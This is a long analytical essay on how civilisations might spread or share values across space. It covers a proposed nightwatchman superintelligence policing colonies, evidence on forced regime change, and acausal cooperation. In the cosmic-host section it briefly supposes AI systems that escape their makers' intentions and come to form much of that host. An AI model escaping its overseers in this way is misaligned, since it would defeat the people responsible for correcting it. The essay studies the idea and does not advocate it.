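The idea of a nightwatchman comes from a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 under an international deal. The supplement mentions the nightwatchman only in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought notes that Parrack and others had considered similar ideas. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* also proposes using one on Earth, as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

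In the scenario, people receive claims to parts of the universe, and some sell theirs. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would still end up owning galaxies, while everyone else became a permanent underclass, though one rich by today's standards. People with a thousand times the resources could run their minds for roughly a thousand times as long. The essay proposes either banning the sale of shares or handing out only the first thousand light years now and letting later generations decide on each further shell.

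A nightwatchman would have to enforce one of these schemes, though it could be any of them. A machine can't enforce "respect property rights" until somebody has decided who owns what, even though the rule sounds minimal and acceptable to almost anyone. The machine would then protect that decision for as long as it lasted, including on planets where nobody had heard of the dispute over ownership.

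The code might also need more rules. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one commenter worried that religious settlers would tell their AI systems to keep them faithful for ever, and that others would copy them to prove their own loyalty. A code limited to property, suffering and universal disasters would allow this. Another participant suggested a rule against permanent commitments made without some awareness of what one is giving up. That may be a good rule, but to enforce it the nightwatchman would have to judge what people understand, which is much more intrusive than counting rockets.

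### Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought admits that launching the nightwatchmen would be a lock-in event. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, and one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people get around it. Forethought replies that the alternatives may lock in more, since a single AI could make every important decision or convert everything reachable into hedonium. That answers people who favour those plans better than it answers people who would rather wait. One reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and watching what went wrong at each stage. The writers of the code would then have some failures to learn from before anyone left.

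A shared flaw would be worse than a bad rule, because the same faulty machine would be in charge of every colony. Forethought suggests building nightwatchmen to several different designs, but notes that more designs mean more chances for one to fail. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are in trouble. If the colonies are divided evenly among ten designs, there is about a 9.6% chance that at least a tenth of them are. Using ten designs is safer if the damage stays local, but using one is safer if a single rogue colony could destroy everything, and nobody yet knows whether that is physically possible.

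Forethought's standard for reliability is also extremely high. The expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, must be far below one. With 10¹⁵ colonies, that number stays below 0.01 only if each nightwatchman has less than about a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of ever failing. Backups and error correction can make computer memory that reliable, but they wouldn't fix a design error, because every backup would contain it.

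The colonists would also lose privacy and some freedom. The nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility and check what the colony's computers were running. Forethought replies that it would intervene only against very serious harms, and that surveillance could be looser where less was at stake. For example, it could let some people evade their galactic taxes, but it could not let anyone experiment with destroying the universe.

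Forethought says nobody should trust any present government with this kind of power, because tools for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do one narrow job and nothing else. Without a guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow set of rules, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only whether the nightwatchman followed its rules, so people would still have to judge whether the rules were good.

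The possible expiry date offers only limited comfort. Ideally, Forethought would have the nightwatchmen switch off only after all the reachable stars had been settled and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies will remain within reach for about another 150 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Forethought argues that most lives may come after the switch-off, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But the early generations would still include vast numbers of people, none of whom would live to see the nightwatchmen switch off. Forethought also acknowledges that the colonies would then be free to create suffering again.

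### Colonists who never agreed

The first colonists could read the code before boarding and stay at home if they disliked it, but their children would not have that choice. Some philosophers have argued that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. David Hume replied in 1748 that, by the same reasoning, a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. A child born in the colony would be in much the same position. Moving to another star wouldn't help her, since any ship that took her there would carry the same nightwatchman.

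Some rules are legitimate without consent. Children are bound by the law against murder without being asked to agree to it, and a ban on destroying the universe is at least as justified. The taxes and the division of property are harder to defend this way. Votes on the code would help, but a colony's votes might have little effect among trillions, and the nightwatchman could keep enforcing the old rules for thousands of years before the result arrived.

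Colonists who held back from launching probes only because the nightwatchman would stop them would be dominated and would share no norm. But the machine might make a real norm possible. A colony content to stay out of a race for the stars may join one for fear that its neighbours will get there first. If it knew that every neighbour had a nightwatchman too, it could safely hold back, and after a few thousand years its people might come to think racing was barbaric.

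### Someone else's star

Forethought's proposal barely addresses what a nightwatchman should do if it arrives somewhere that is already inhabited. It mentions aliens only as a possible threat. This is a natural omission for human writers. In *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, Michaud points out that for forty years nearly everyone who wrote about contact assumed that the aliens would be more advanced and would affect us. If we send machines to other stars, we may be the more advanced civilisation and affect them.

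The code might protect the inhabitants at first. If they owned their planet and its sun, the nightwatchman would have to keep the settlers off. But somebody would need to decide whether they also owned the outer planets, which they might not have discovered, and whether creatures with no idea of property could own anything. The settlers' ancestors would have written the code without knowing these creatures existed.

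The argument for nightwatchmen also applies beyond human colonies. Forethought wants an unchallengeable enforcer in "every single inhabited star system" because any of them could race, cause immense suffering or endanger the rest. Civilisation B could do all of those things as easily as a colony from Earth. Leaving B alone would create a gap in enforcement, but taking control of B would be conquest, even if the nightwatchman's code were narrow and its intentions good.

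An advanced civilisation could choose to watch others instead. In *From AI to distant probes*, Vinding (2024) imagines AI probes from Earth that study life around other stars and focus on civilisations approaching their own level, partly to stay in control. Less advanced beings would hardly notice the probes and couldn't understand their motives. Vinding then asks the reader to imagine another civilisation's probes watching Earth in the same way. People who like the idea of humans watching another planet may be less comfortable with being watched themselves.

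If B had already sent out nightwatchmen of its own, each side's machines would have instructions to keep a decisive advantage over everyone in the system, and they couldn't both succeed. The machines might negotiate a shared code, as Intelsat's members did, but only if their makers had allowed them to accept less than complete control.

The nightwatchman could also tell B what it was and offer to enforce B's contracts if B accepted the code. B could then use the nightwatchman much as a country uses the international post. This would be a real offer as long as B could decline and carry on as before. But if B declined and later built a self-replicating probe, the nightwatchman would have to let the probe leave or shoot it down.

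## What would force achieve, and do imposed values last?

If civilisation A shot down civilisation B's probe, B's people would still want to launch another. For a more lasting result, A could try to convert B's people to its values, rule them while they keep their own beliefs, or replace them with its own settlers or machines. Only conversion would pass A's values to another civilisation. Rule would secure obedience only for as long as A could enforce it, and replacement would leave nobody in B to hold any values.

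While a conqueror can still use force, it can be hard to tell whether people have adopted its values or are only obeying. Charlemagne, king of the Franks, fought the pagan Saxons for about thirty years and made refusing baptism punishable by death. Less than two centuries later, the Saxon king Otto I was the most powerful Christian ruler in western Europe, and he founded bishoprics to convert the Slavs. After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on most of eastern Europe, and schools there taught communism for four decades. Most of those governments fell within a few months in 1989, once Soviet leaders made clear they would not send troops to save them.

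Conversion takes more resources than rule at first, but rule has to go on for ever. If converting B took 50 units of A's resources and ruling it took one unit per century, rule would use fewer resources for the first 5,000 years. A civilisation that plans for millions of years would do better to convert B, unless machines allowed it to rule B using almost no resources.

### Reasons to attack

A civilisation might attack its neighbour's resources even if it had no use for them. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg, a researcher on the far future, gives the example of a civilisation that cared only about reducing suffering. It would want to take resources from a neighbour that caused pain, even if the neighbour insisted it was making life better on average. Converting the neighbour would solve the problem, but so would ruling it or destroying everything it owned.

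Another reason is to stop anyone from escaping. In *Hidden universal expansion*, Stuart Armstrong considers an expanding civilisation whose light reaches us before its machines do. With a hundred years' warning, we might rush to build advanced AI, surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm) and launch escape ships at a large fraction of the speed of light. The expanding civilisation might never catch those ships, and the people aboard could spend billions of years developing weapons to use against it. Armstrong concludes that it should hide until it has surrounded everyone who might run, even if that means waiting years or decades to build its own Dyson swarms.

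If a civilisation starts expanding at speed *v* from a distance *d*, the warning time is *d*/*v* − *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light, it would give us a hundred years' warning if it started 900 light years away. At 99%, it would have to start about 9,900 light years away to give the same warning. A fast-expanding civilisation also has few outside observers to worry about, because it has already filled (*v*/*c*)³ of the volume its light has reached, which is 73% at the lower speed and 97% at the higher one.

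One commenter on Armstrong's post thought hiding was needlessly complicated, since the attacker could fire self-replicating nanobots at every star. The reply was that the next civilisation must not notice the attack, and that nobody knows whether such an attack could be fast and discreet while using few resources.

Hiding also rules out most other ways of spreading values. While A conceals itself, it can't set an example, argue its case or invite anyone to join a network. If A fears runaways, it therefore has to put off persuasion until it has surrounded B, and by then B can't safely refuse.

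### Dangers that one civilisation could cause

Force may look necessary if a single civilisation could destroy all the others. Jordan Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, describes four such dangers:

- **Vacuum decay.** A very powerful experiment might tip empty space into a more stable state. This would create a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and changed the physics of everything it reached.
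- **Harmful ideas.** Some piece of information might be so contagious and so damaging that it toppled civilisations.
- **Self-replicating warships.** Someone could release armed machines to hunt down civilisations across the galaxy.
- **Faster-than-light travel.** If it is possible, an attacker might strike before anyone could detect it.

All four are speculative. Stone estimates a 20% to 70% chance, "depending on the day", that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation.

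Settling more stars makes these dangers worse, because each settlement is another place where a disaster could start. Stone argues that the risk comes from civilisations being powerful, numerous and different in their goals, and that changing any one of these would reduce it. Differences in goals are probably the easiest to change, and spreading values could reduce them. If all advanced civilisations agreed that nobody should take risks with the universe, they would have little need for force.

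Persuasion would have to work almost everywhere to prevent vacuum decay, though. If A persuades 999 civilisations out of 1,000, the one that refuses can still trigger it and destroy the others. The same success rate would get A nearly everything it could hope for if it only wanted more music.

Stone's alternative is to limit the resources any civilisation may hold, so that none has enough energy to start a disaster. An enforcer with far greater resources would rule the others without converting them to its values, as in the nightwatchman proposal. The limit wouldn't stop dangers that need little energy, and the enforcer might become corrupt, its values might drift, or it might cause the disaster itself. Civilisations could instead police one another, but a few might decide the limit was foolish and pool their resources. Stone expects this to happen often among billions of civilisations with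 different values.

An enforcer is much harder to set up if other civilisations exist. It would have to dominate peoples it had not created, or negotiate with them despite enormous differences. Stone finds it uncomfortable that this strengthens the case for expanding quickly, since a small, cautious civilisation might have no say in how others managed the danger. But B can reason the same way, and a war between two would-be enforcers could be more dangerous than leaving both alone, particularly if the loser could start vacuum decay and had nothing left to live for.

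### Quiet rulers

Vinding, who imagined AI probes from Earth watching other civilisations, also proposed in 2024 that "quiet expansionist" civilisations might spread as far as Hanson's grabby ones without making visible changes. They would let life develop in their territory, which could in theory already include Earth, and step in only to stop new civilisations from rivalling their technology and power.

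Under such rulers, B could keep its music, religions and politics, and lose only the chance to become their equal. B would not be following a norm, because it would not know of any.

Vinding suggests several reasons an advanced civilisation might stay quiet. Its rulers might have less to fight over among themselves if they built little. They might want to learn from young civilisations, or to hide from enemies. Staying quiet might also be a stable arrangement that suits everyone, much as states leave international waters alone because others would unite against an invader. He adds that much more advanced beings may have motives we can't imagine.

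Like the zoo hypothesis, quiet rule seems open to the objection that a single defector could end it. Vinding replies that a much larger loyal faction could chase down any rebels, and that separate civilisations wouldn't all have to agree, because if the first civilisation to expand within a billion light years were quiet, it could impose its policy on everyone who came later. Both replies assume that the rulers have overwhelming force.

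His main positive argument is that quiet rule would allow more observers like us than grabby expansion would, because grabby civilisations prevent new ones from arising in their territory, while quiet ones let them develop for a time. Some philosophers hold that we should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it predicts. If quiet rule allowed ten times as many civilisations at our stage as grabby expansion did, this principle would raise the probability of quiet rule from an initial 10% to about 53%, assuming those were the only two possibilities.

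Vinding acknowledges that they aren't. He also warns that such arguments are notoriously hard to assess, and presents the whole picture as a neglected conjecture. The conjecture doesn't readily explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early, which Hanson and colleagues designed their model to explain. Vinding answers that we may not be early. Quiet rulers might also stop new life from arising once they met a rival and no longer had reason to hide.

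Buhler raised the main objection in the comments, which was that civilisations that spent resources on staying hidden would expand more slowly than others, so selection would work against them. Vinding replied that huge visible structures take resources too, that small scouts may be the fastest way to claim territory, and that both kinds of civilisation might be able to reach the highest possible speed. His reply is convincing about speed but less so about strength, because quiet rulers could be badly outmatched by a neighbour that had used the full power of every star it owned.

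### Attack and defence between the stars

How much A would lose by using force depends partly on whether space favours attackers or defenders. Sandberg thinks the answer changes with scale. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, and the target can move. Once civilisations learn to cross interstellar distances well, individual solar systems may become easy to reach, and rivals would find it hard to share one. War across a galaxy might again take too long to organise. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe separates the combatants for good, and even vacuum decay could destroy only part of the universe.

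Stone also expects defenders to have the advantage, but doesn't know how large it would be. For example, a star system could surround itself with debris that would wreck anything arriving at close to the speed of light.

Defenders could lose their advantage if they can't move. A one-kilogram object travelling at 90% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. If A fired one from ten light years away, B could see the launch only about thirteen months before the object arrived. People living in thousands of mobile habitats could scatter in that time, but a planet would stay in its predictable orbit. Faster-than-light travel would remove even that warning. B's defences would also be useless if A could persuade the people who operated them to change sides.

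Weapons like these can only destroy. They could help A deny resources to B or clear a system for settlers, but ruling B would require a presence there, and converting its people would require leaving them alive. Attacking B could therefore take far fewer resources than occupying it.

The gap in technology may matter more than distance. One commenter on Armstrong's post guessed that a small probe with mature technology would defeat a primitive civilisation but could not even trouble a nearly mature one. No attacker could gain by invading a system with a Dyson swarm and advanced AI. If that is right, B is easy to conquer only for a short time. Suppose A lives 500 light years away and sends a force at half the speed of light as soon as it detects B's first radio signals. The force arrives 1,500 years after B sent them, when B might be nearly mature itself. A could avoid the delay by stationing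 machines near B in advance, as Vinding's quiet rulers do.

A weaker civilisation might threaten to destroy its own resources. Another commenter called this "scorched earth" strategy the most effective defence, since it leaves an invader with nothing to gain. But it deters only invaders who want those resources. Sandberg's suffering-reducers would welcome the destruction, and so would A if it only wanted to prevent B from becoming a competitor.

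### Is influence cheaper than conquest?

In the earlier example about music, war was better for A than conversion only if A lost less than 45 units by fighting. If defenders had a strong advantage, A would lose more than that, so it would send teachers instead. If B's values were also too settled to change, A would do best to trade with B or leave it alone.

Distance also favours influence over force, because a message travels at the speed of light and an army can't. Some of Armstrong's readers imagined a war between two distant civilisations in which one sends messages to naive young worlds behind the enemy's lines. If the inhabitants of one of these worlds ran the program in such a message, their world could become a base for the sender's probes long before the sender's fleet could arrive. The message would be a weapon that recruits or subverts, but it would work only where somebody was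 listening.

A would need a lot of resources to conquer a distant, mature civilisation and would find it hard to persuade, so that civilisation would be fairly safe from both. A young civilisation like ours would take few resources to conquer, and probably few to persuade, if A's machines were already in its solar system. The resources needed would then barely affect A's choice between force and persuasion, so we would depend on its ethics.

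### Governments imposed from outside

Human armies have often tried to give other countries a new political system. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, studied whether military intervention promotes democracy. In an account of their research for the Hoover Institution, they counted more than 35 American interventions in developing countries after the Second World War. Only one of the countries, Colombia after 1989, became a full and stable democracy within ten years. Neighbouring countries generally made more progress. The count includes flyovers and advisory missions, which nobody would expect to transform a country. They also accept that they can't always separate cause from effect.

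They blame the interveners' motives. A government that invades usually wants the new regime to support its foreign policy, and free elections might produce one that doesn't. A friendly autocrat or a rigged electoral system is more dependable. A would face the same choice. If it wanted B to govern itself and also to give up self-replicating probes, it would have to decide what to do if B voted to build them.

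Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state forced out another's government. Their policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that on average these countries gained little democracy compared with similar countries whose governments had not been overthrown. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones. Removing only the leader worked worst, partly because the replacement often had few supporters at home and could not risk a fair election.

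Building new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, seemed to help. Reviewing the research in *Article Review 26*, Peceny (2014) explains that this effect was strong when Downes and Monten used all their data. When they compared only countries with similar starting conditions, it was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that large up to one time in ten. Peceny also thinks their definition leaves out relevant cases. Including peace settlements such as the one in Bosnia, and pressure on allies such as El Salvador, might make intervention look better, though including failed attempts might make it look worse.

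Even obedience is hard to impose through a new government. Downes and O'Rourke found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that changing a regime by force damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. More than 40% of countries whose regimes were changed had a civil war within ten years, according to an essay by Downes excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*. Many were probably unstable already, so the intervention may not have caused every war. A review of Downes's later book in Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that replacing only the leader is the most common kind of regime change and the most likely to end in civil war.

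The invaded society suffers most of the human losses. By the conservative estimates that Downes and Monten cite, the Iraq war killed about 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. If A counted only its own losses, it would judge war to be much less harmful than if it also counted B's.

### Bombs and services in Vietnam

Comparing countries is difficult because armies don't choose their targets at random. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided this problem by using the way the American military rounded its scores for hamlets during the Vietnam War. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to a whole number before printing it. Planners used the printed number to help choose where to bomb. A hamlet that scored 3.49 would appear as a 3 and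 one that scored 3.51 as a 4, although they were practically identical, and planes were more likely to bomb the first.

By comparing hamlets just above and just below these cut-offs, Dell and Querubin could estimate what bombing did. The table gives their estimates for moving from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a squad of Viet Cong (communist) guerrillas | +27 | 38% |
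| Local government collects taxes systematically | −25 | 70% |
| All posts on the village committee are filled | −21 | 84% |
| Hamlet has access to a primary school | −16 | 88% |
| People take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 | 29% |

The United States wanted a South Vietnamese state that its people would support against communism, but American bombing reduced that support. Accounts from the time suggest that pilots could not tell guerrillas from farmers, and that bombing farmers led people to join the guerrillas.

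Dell and Querubin also compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on overwhelming firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other placed soldiers in villages and supported schools and clinics. The Viet Cong were 48 percentage points less likely to attack a hamlet on the Marines' side. In surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans.

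That is good evidence that providing services works better than bombing, although the two forces may have differed in other ways. It is weaker evidence that the Marines converted anyone, because the Viet Cong's political organisation was about as common on the Marines' side of the boundary as on the Army's. Dell and Querubin did not test whether either approach was better than staying out. Both regions fell to a North Vietnamese offensive in 1975.

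### Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan are the main exceptions. The Allies occupied both in 1945, rewrote their political systems and, within a few years, turned two enemies into democratic allies. American officials largely drafted Japan's constitution, and Japan kept it long after the occupation ended in 1952. Democracy also became popular in both countries, which suggests that people adopted the new values and didn't just obey.

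Downes and Monten point out that both countries were already industrialised and had little ethnic or linguistic division. Both had also held competitive elections before their dictatorships, so the occupiers could work with politicians, lawyers and voters who remembered how elections worked. Downes and Monten exclude France, Belgium and the Netherlands, where the Allies only restored democracies that the Germans had interrupted. By that standard, the Allies were partly restoring democracy in West Germany too.

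The occupiers had other advantages. The old regimes had led their countries to complete defeat, and few people wanted them back. Many Germans and Japanese also saw the United States as protection against the Soviet Union. An occupier that brought strange ideas about probes to a thriving, undefeated B would have none of these advantages.

### What a mature civilisation could do differently

A mature civilisation could remove the causes of many of the human failures. American pilots bombed farmers because they could not tell them from guerrillas, but A might be able to track every person on B's planet. Governments withdraw when voters tire of an occupation, but A's machines could stay for a million years.

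Time alone might convert B. If 90% of each generation of resisters passed the cause on to the next, and nobody new joined, the resisters' share of the population would fall to about one 200th of its original size after fifty generations. Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, and although Mexicans reshaped the religion missionaries and soldiers had brought, nearly four in five still called themselves Catholic in 2020. The studies of regime change leave out such cases because they cover only countries that stayed formally independent.

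But occupation can also make people pass on their loyalties more carefully. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in 1795, yet the Poles kept enough of their national identity to found a new state after 123 years without one. Nor could A wait for B's older generations to die if B's people no longer died of old age. If B saw A coming, it might use stored minds and self-checking machines to lock in its values before A arrived. A could then only rule B, replace it or retreat. The threat of forced conversion could therefore fill the galaxy with civilisations that nobody could ever persuade to change their values.

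A might instead rewrite B's minds directly. No human conqueror has been able to do this, so history is little help in judging whether the change would last. A could monitor B's minds and rewrite any that drifted back. If A changed only their opinion about probes, B's people would still be recognisably the same people. Changing everything A disliked would be closer to replacing them, because their bodies would remain but their values would be A's.

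In that case, A would have achieved as much by seeding lifeless worlds, unless it wanted B's territory or feared what B would do with it.

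## Could civilisations come to share norms without ever making contact?

Two civilisations more than 33 billion light years apart can never affect the same place, so neither can persuade or conquer the other. They might still follow the same rule, either because each worked it out alone or because each expects the other to follow it.

People can coordinate without communicating, at least on a small scale. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. But they all knew the city and its customs. Civilisations with no common history would have to base their choices on logic, physics or problems that every civilisation faces.

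### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom argues that the members of what he calls the "cosmic host" may share norms, and that humanity would have reason to follow them.

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because it could exist in several ways. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, some of them extremely advanced. Some physical theories add other universes. We might be living in a computer simulation, which somebody would have to be running. A god would also count, and so would a superintelligence that humans built later. Bostrom is much less confident about nearby civilisations, and thinks it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any besides ours.

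The host may not control every part of the cosmos. Some parts may be too far away for its members to reach, or its members may have reasons not to intervene, like a simulator who would spoil an experiment by interfering. The host may still care what happens there. It might wish the inhabitants well, or one member might want humans to behave in a certain way because another member bases its own conduct on how it expects humans to behave.

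The host could influence such places by basing its conduct at home on what it expects of us, or it may only have to wait until a young civilisation comes within its reach. That could happen when ships arrive, or when the civilisation builds a superintelligence that joins the host.

The members might agree because they have come to want similar things, or because they coordinate despite wanting different things. Bostrom allows that they may do neither and work at cross purposes. Even then, he suggests, they might favour a common rule, as two countries at war might both want an arbiter strong enough to make them stop fighting.

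Finally, he gives reasons for a newcomer to comply. Some are prudential, since the host's response may affect the newcomer's interests. Others are moral, and he offers three possible grounds for them:

- Cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, might be part of what morality is.
- We might owe others some deference anyway. A passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should respect the others' wish to keep the window open, even if he is strong enough to shut it.
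- If there are moral truths, minds far better than ours are more likely to have found them.

Bostrom concludes that humans should approach the host with humility, and that any superintelligence they build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates and respects cosmic norms.

The weakest step in the argument is from the host's existence to agreement among its members. An infinite universe makes advanced civilisations certain, but it also makes it likely that they include every kind, from those that try to spread their values to those that avoid contact. The same assumption that supports the host's existence therefore makes it harder to believe that its members want anything in common.

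### Would mature civilisations converge?

Bostrom suggests that advanced societies with AI advisers and reliable ways to redesign themselves might drift towards the same values or universal norms. He doesn't see humanity's present disagreements as strong evidence against this, because technology is about to change the conditions of life so much. He also suggests that if AI systems that escape their makers' intentions nearly always go wrong in the same direction, the host might consist largely of such systems, all agreeing with each other.

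The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years, which makes their histories a natural experiment in whether separate societies develop the same norms. When Hernán Cortés saw the great market at Tlatelolco in 1519, he described judges who settled disputes and inspectors who broke false measures. Both hemispheres had independently developed farming, cities, taxes and kings, as well as slavery and wars of conquest, but they had different gods. Similar problems seem to have produced similar institutions, but much less agreement about what is sacred. Since everyone involved was human, this comparison probably overstates how far separate species would converge.

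*What can we say about the cosmic host*, the March 2026 essay cited earlier, gives another reason to expect some convergence. Any civilisation that relies on AI advisers must be able to audit and correct them, so different civilisations might build similar institutions for doing so. But the essay also cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that humanlike intelligence is a recent accident of our own lineage. Octopuses, for example, also have dextrous limbs but have not built radio telescopes.

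If civilisations did converge, many would share values but not norms, because a civilisation that has concluded that torture is wrong will refrain from it whatever others do. To share a norm, civilisations that can't observe each other need some way of knowing what to expect of one another.

### Cooperating with a stranger who thinks alike

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposes a way civilisations could come to share norms without contact. His idea, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, is that an agent's own decision can be evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will decide.

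Suppose civilisation A values music and civilisation B values wilderness, wherever they occur, and the two are too far apart ever to communicate. If each uses all its resources for its own purposes, each gets 10 units of what it values. A could instead leave some of its planets wild, losing 2 units of music and giving B 6 units of wilderness. B could likewise fill some barren valleys with music, losing 2 units of wilderness and giving A 6 units of music.

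| | B makes the concession | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes the concession** | A gets 14, B gets 14 | A gets 8, B gets 16 |
| **A refuses** | A gets 16, B gets 8 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by refusing, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. The same is true for B, so both refuse and each gets 10 when it could have had 14. But if B were an exact copy of A except for its tastes, and thought about the problem in the same way, the two would always choose alike. A could then expect 14 if it conceded and 10 if it refused. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what A's choice reveals about B's, recommends conceding.

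A can have reason to concede even if B is not an exact copy of it. If *p* is the probability that B concedes given that A does, and *q* is the probability that B concedes given that A refuses, A can expect 8 + 6*p* from conceding and 10 + 6*q* from refusing. It should therefore concede if *p* − *q* is more than one third. With probabilities of 90% and 20%, conceding is better, by 13.4 to 11.2, but with 60% and 40%, refusing is better, by 12.4 to 11.6.

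The more agents there are, the weaker the link between their choices can be while still giving each a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people, chosen because they think alike, each privately choose whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Each player gets $5 if everyone takes the money and $38 if everyone gives. A player should give if doing so would raise her estimate of each other player's chance of giving by more than 13 percentage points. With a thousand players, a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Oesterheld thinks the universe or multiverse probably contains a vast number of agents, some of whom reason about such problems as we do.

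A also doesn't have to help the civilisation that can help it. A might help B, B might help C, and C might help A, even if none of them could repay the one that helped it. Oesterheld argues that cooperators would gain most if they all pursued the same weighted mixture of everyone's values. But they would need some idea of what those values were, and they could help only civilisations that care about what happens in places they will never see.

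There is also no way to cheat in secret. If A planned to benefit from B's concession without making one itself, it would have to expect B to be planning the same.

### Correlation with the wrong civilisations

A's decision is also evidence about what civilisations that share its values will do, and this can cancel the benefit of conceding. Suppose a million civilisations love music and a million love wilderness, with the same gains and losses as before. A's decision to concede leads it to expect an extra 10% of the music-lovers to concede too, which reduces the total by 200,000 units of music. If it also leads A to expect an extra 5% of the wilderness-lovers to concede, they will add 300,000 units, so A should concede. If it leads A to expect only an extra 1% of them to concede, they will add 60,000, so A should refuse.

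DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He considers this a reason to doubt that evidential cooperation should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. Lukas Finnveden is more optimistic, though very uncertain. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, he guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as informative about people with different values as about people who share his, and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. At exactly 10%, and with equal numbers on each side, an agent should make only those concessions that benefit the other side more than ten times as much as they harm its own.

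In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Stuart Armstrong points out that it would be foolish to cooperate in this way with a causal decision theorist, who would not reciprocate. He imagines mystical brands that make their bearers cooperate, but only with bearers of the same brand. There could be many such groups, each cooperating internally and ignoring the rest. If the agents had a common ancestor, it would want them all to take every brand they could get. A civilisation can't police colonies that have drifted beyond contact, but Armstrong's example suggests it could give them all the same way of reasoning before they leave. Colonies whose tastes had diverged would then still expect consideration from each other.

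Contact might weaken this kind of cooperation. A's decision can be evidence about B's only while A doesn't know what B has done. If A sees through a telescope that B refused to concede long ago, A can no longer treat its own concession as evidence that B conceded too. Finnveden warns that evidential reasoners can lose influence by learning too much too early. They would then have to fall back on ordinary bargaining.

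### What it would mean for missionaries

Anyone who accepts this reasoning has less reason to spread their own values. Suppose A, which loves music, is about to spend 5 units of resources converting a neighbour that loves wilderness. If others reason as A does, wilderness-lovers elsewhere are about to spend 5 units converting neighbours that love music. If both campaigns win equal numbers of converts, each side ends up with as many followers as before and 5 fewer units of resources. Johannes Treutlein notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) that some moral advocacy could become ineffective for this reason.

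Finnveden draws a similar conclusion about factions on Earth. Supporters of one set of values could put resources into a struggle for influence or into something their opponents also want, such as preventing a catastrophe. If they choose the shared goal, they may lose some influence on Earth, but they can expect their opponents' counterparts on other planets to make the same choice. The argument applies only to values that concern the whole universe. Finnveden doubts that competition between countries or AI companies is mainly about such values, and doesn't think the argument currently changes much in practice.

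Oesterheld recommends promoting moral pluralism, moral reflection and cooperation, because agents with many different values would benefit from them. A civilisation that accepted his argument might still try to persuade others to be tolerant.

### What the norms might be

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that civilisations would do better to ask what nearly everyone could accept than to look for individual trading partners. In stories about deals between civilisations that never meet, each usually simulates the other, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch thinks reasoning takes much less computation than simulation. He appeals to Payor's lemma, a result in logic that shows how two parties can each rely on the other without an infinite regress.

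Let *x* stand for "both civilisations keep the rule". Suppose both are disposed to keep the rule as soon as someone can prove this conditional: "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The proof that they will keep it then runs as follows:

1. If *x* is true, the conditional is true as well, since its second half is.
2. So anyone with a proof of *x* could turn it into a proof of the conditional.
3. Given how the civilisations are disposed, a proof of the conditional would make *x* true.
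4. Therefore, if *x* is provable, *x* is true. This is the conditional itself, and it has now been proved.
5. Given how the civilisations are disposed, they keep the rule.

The logic is sound, but it requires each civilisation to know how the other is inclined to act. Civilisations that have never met could only guess at this, unlike two computer programs that can read each other's code.

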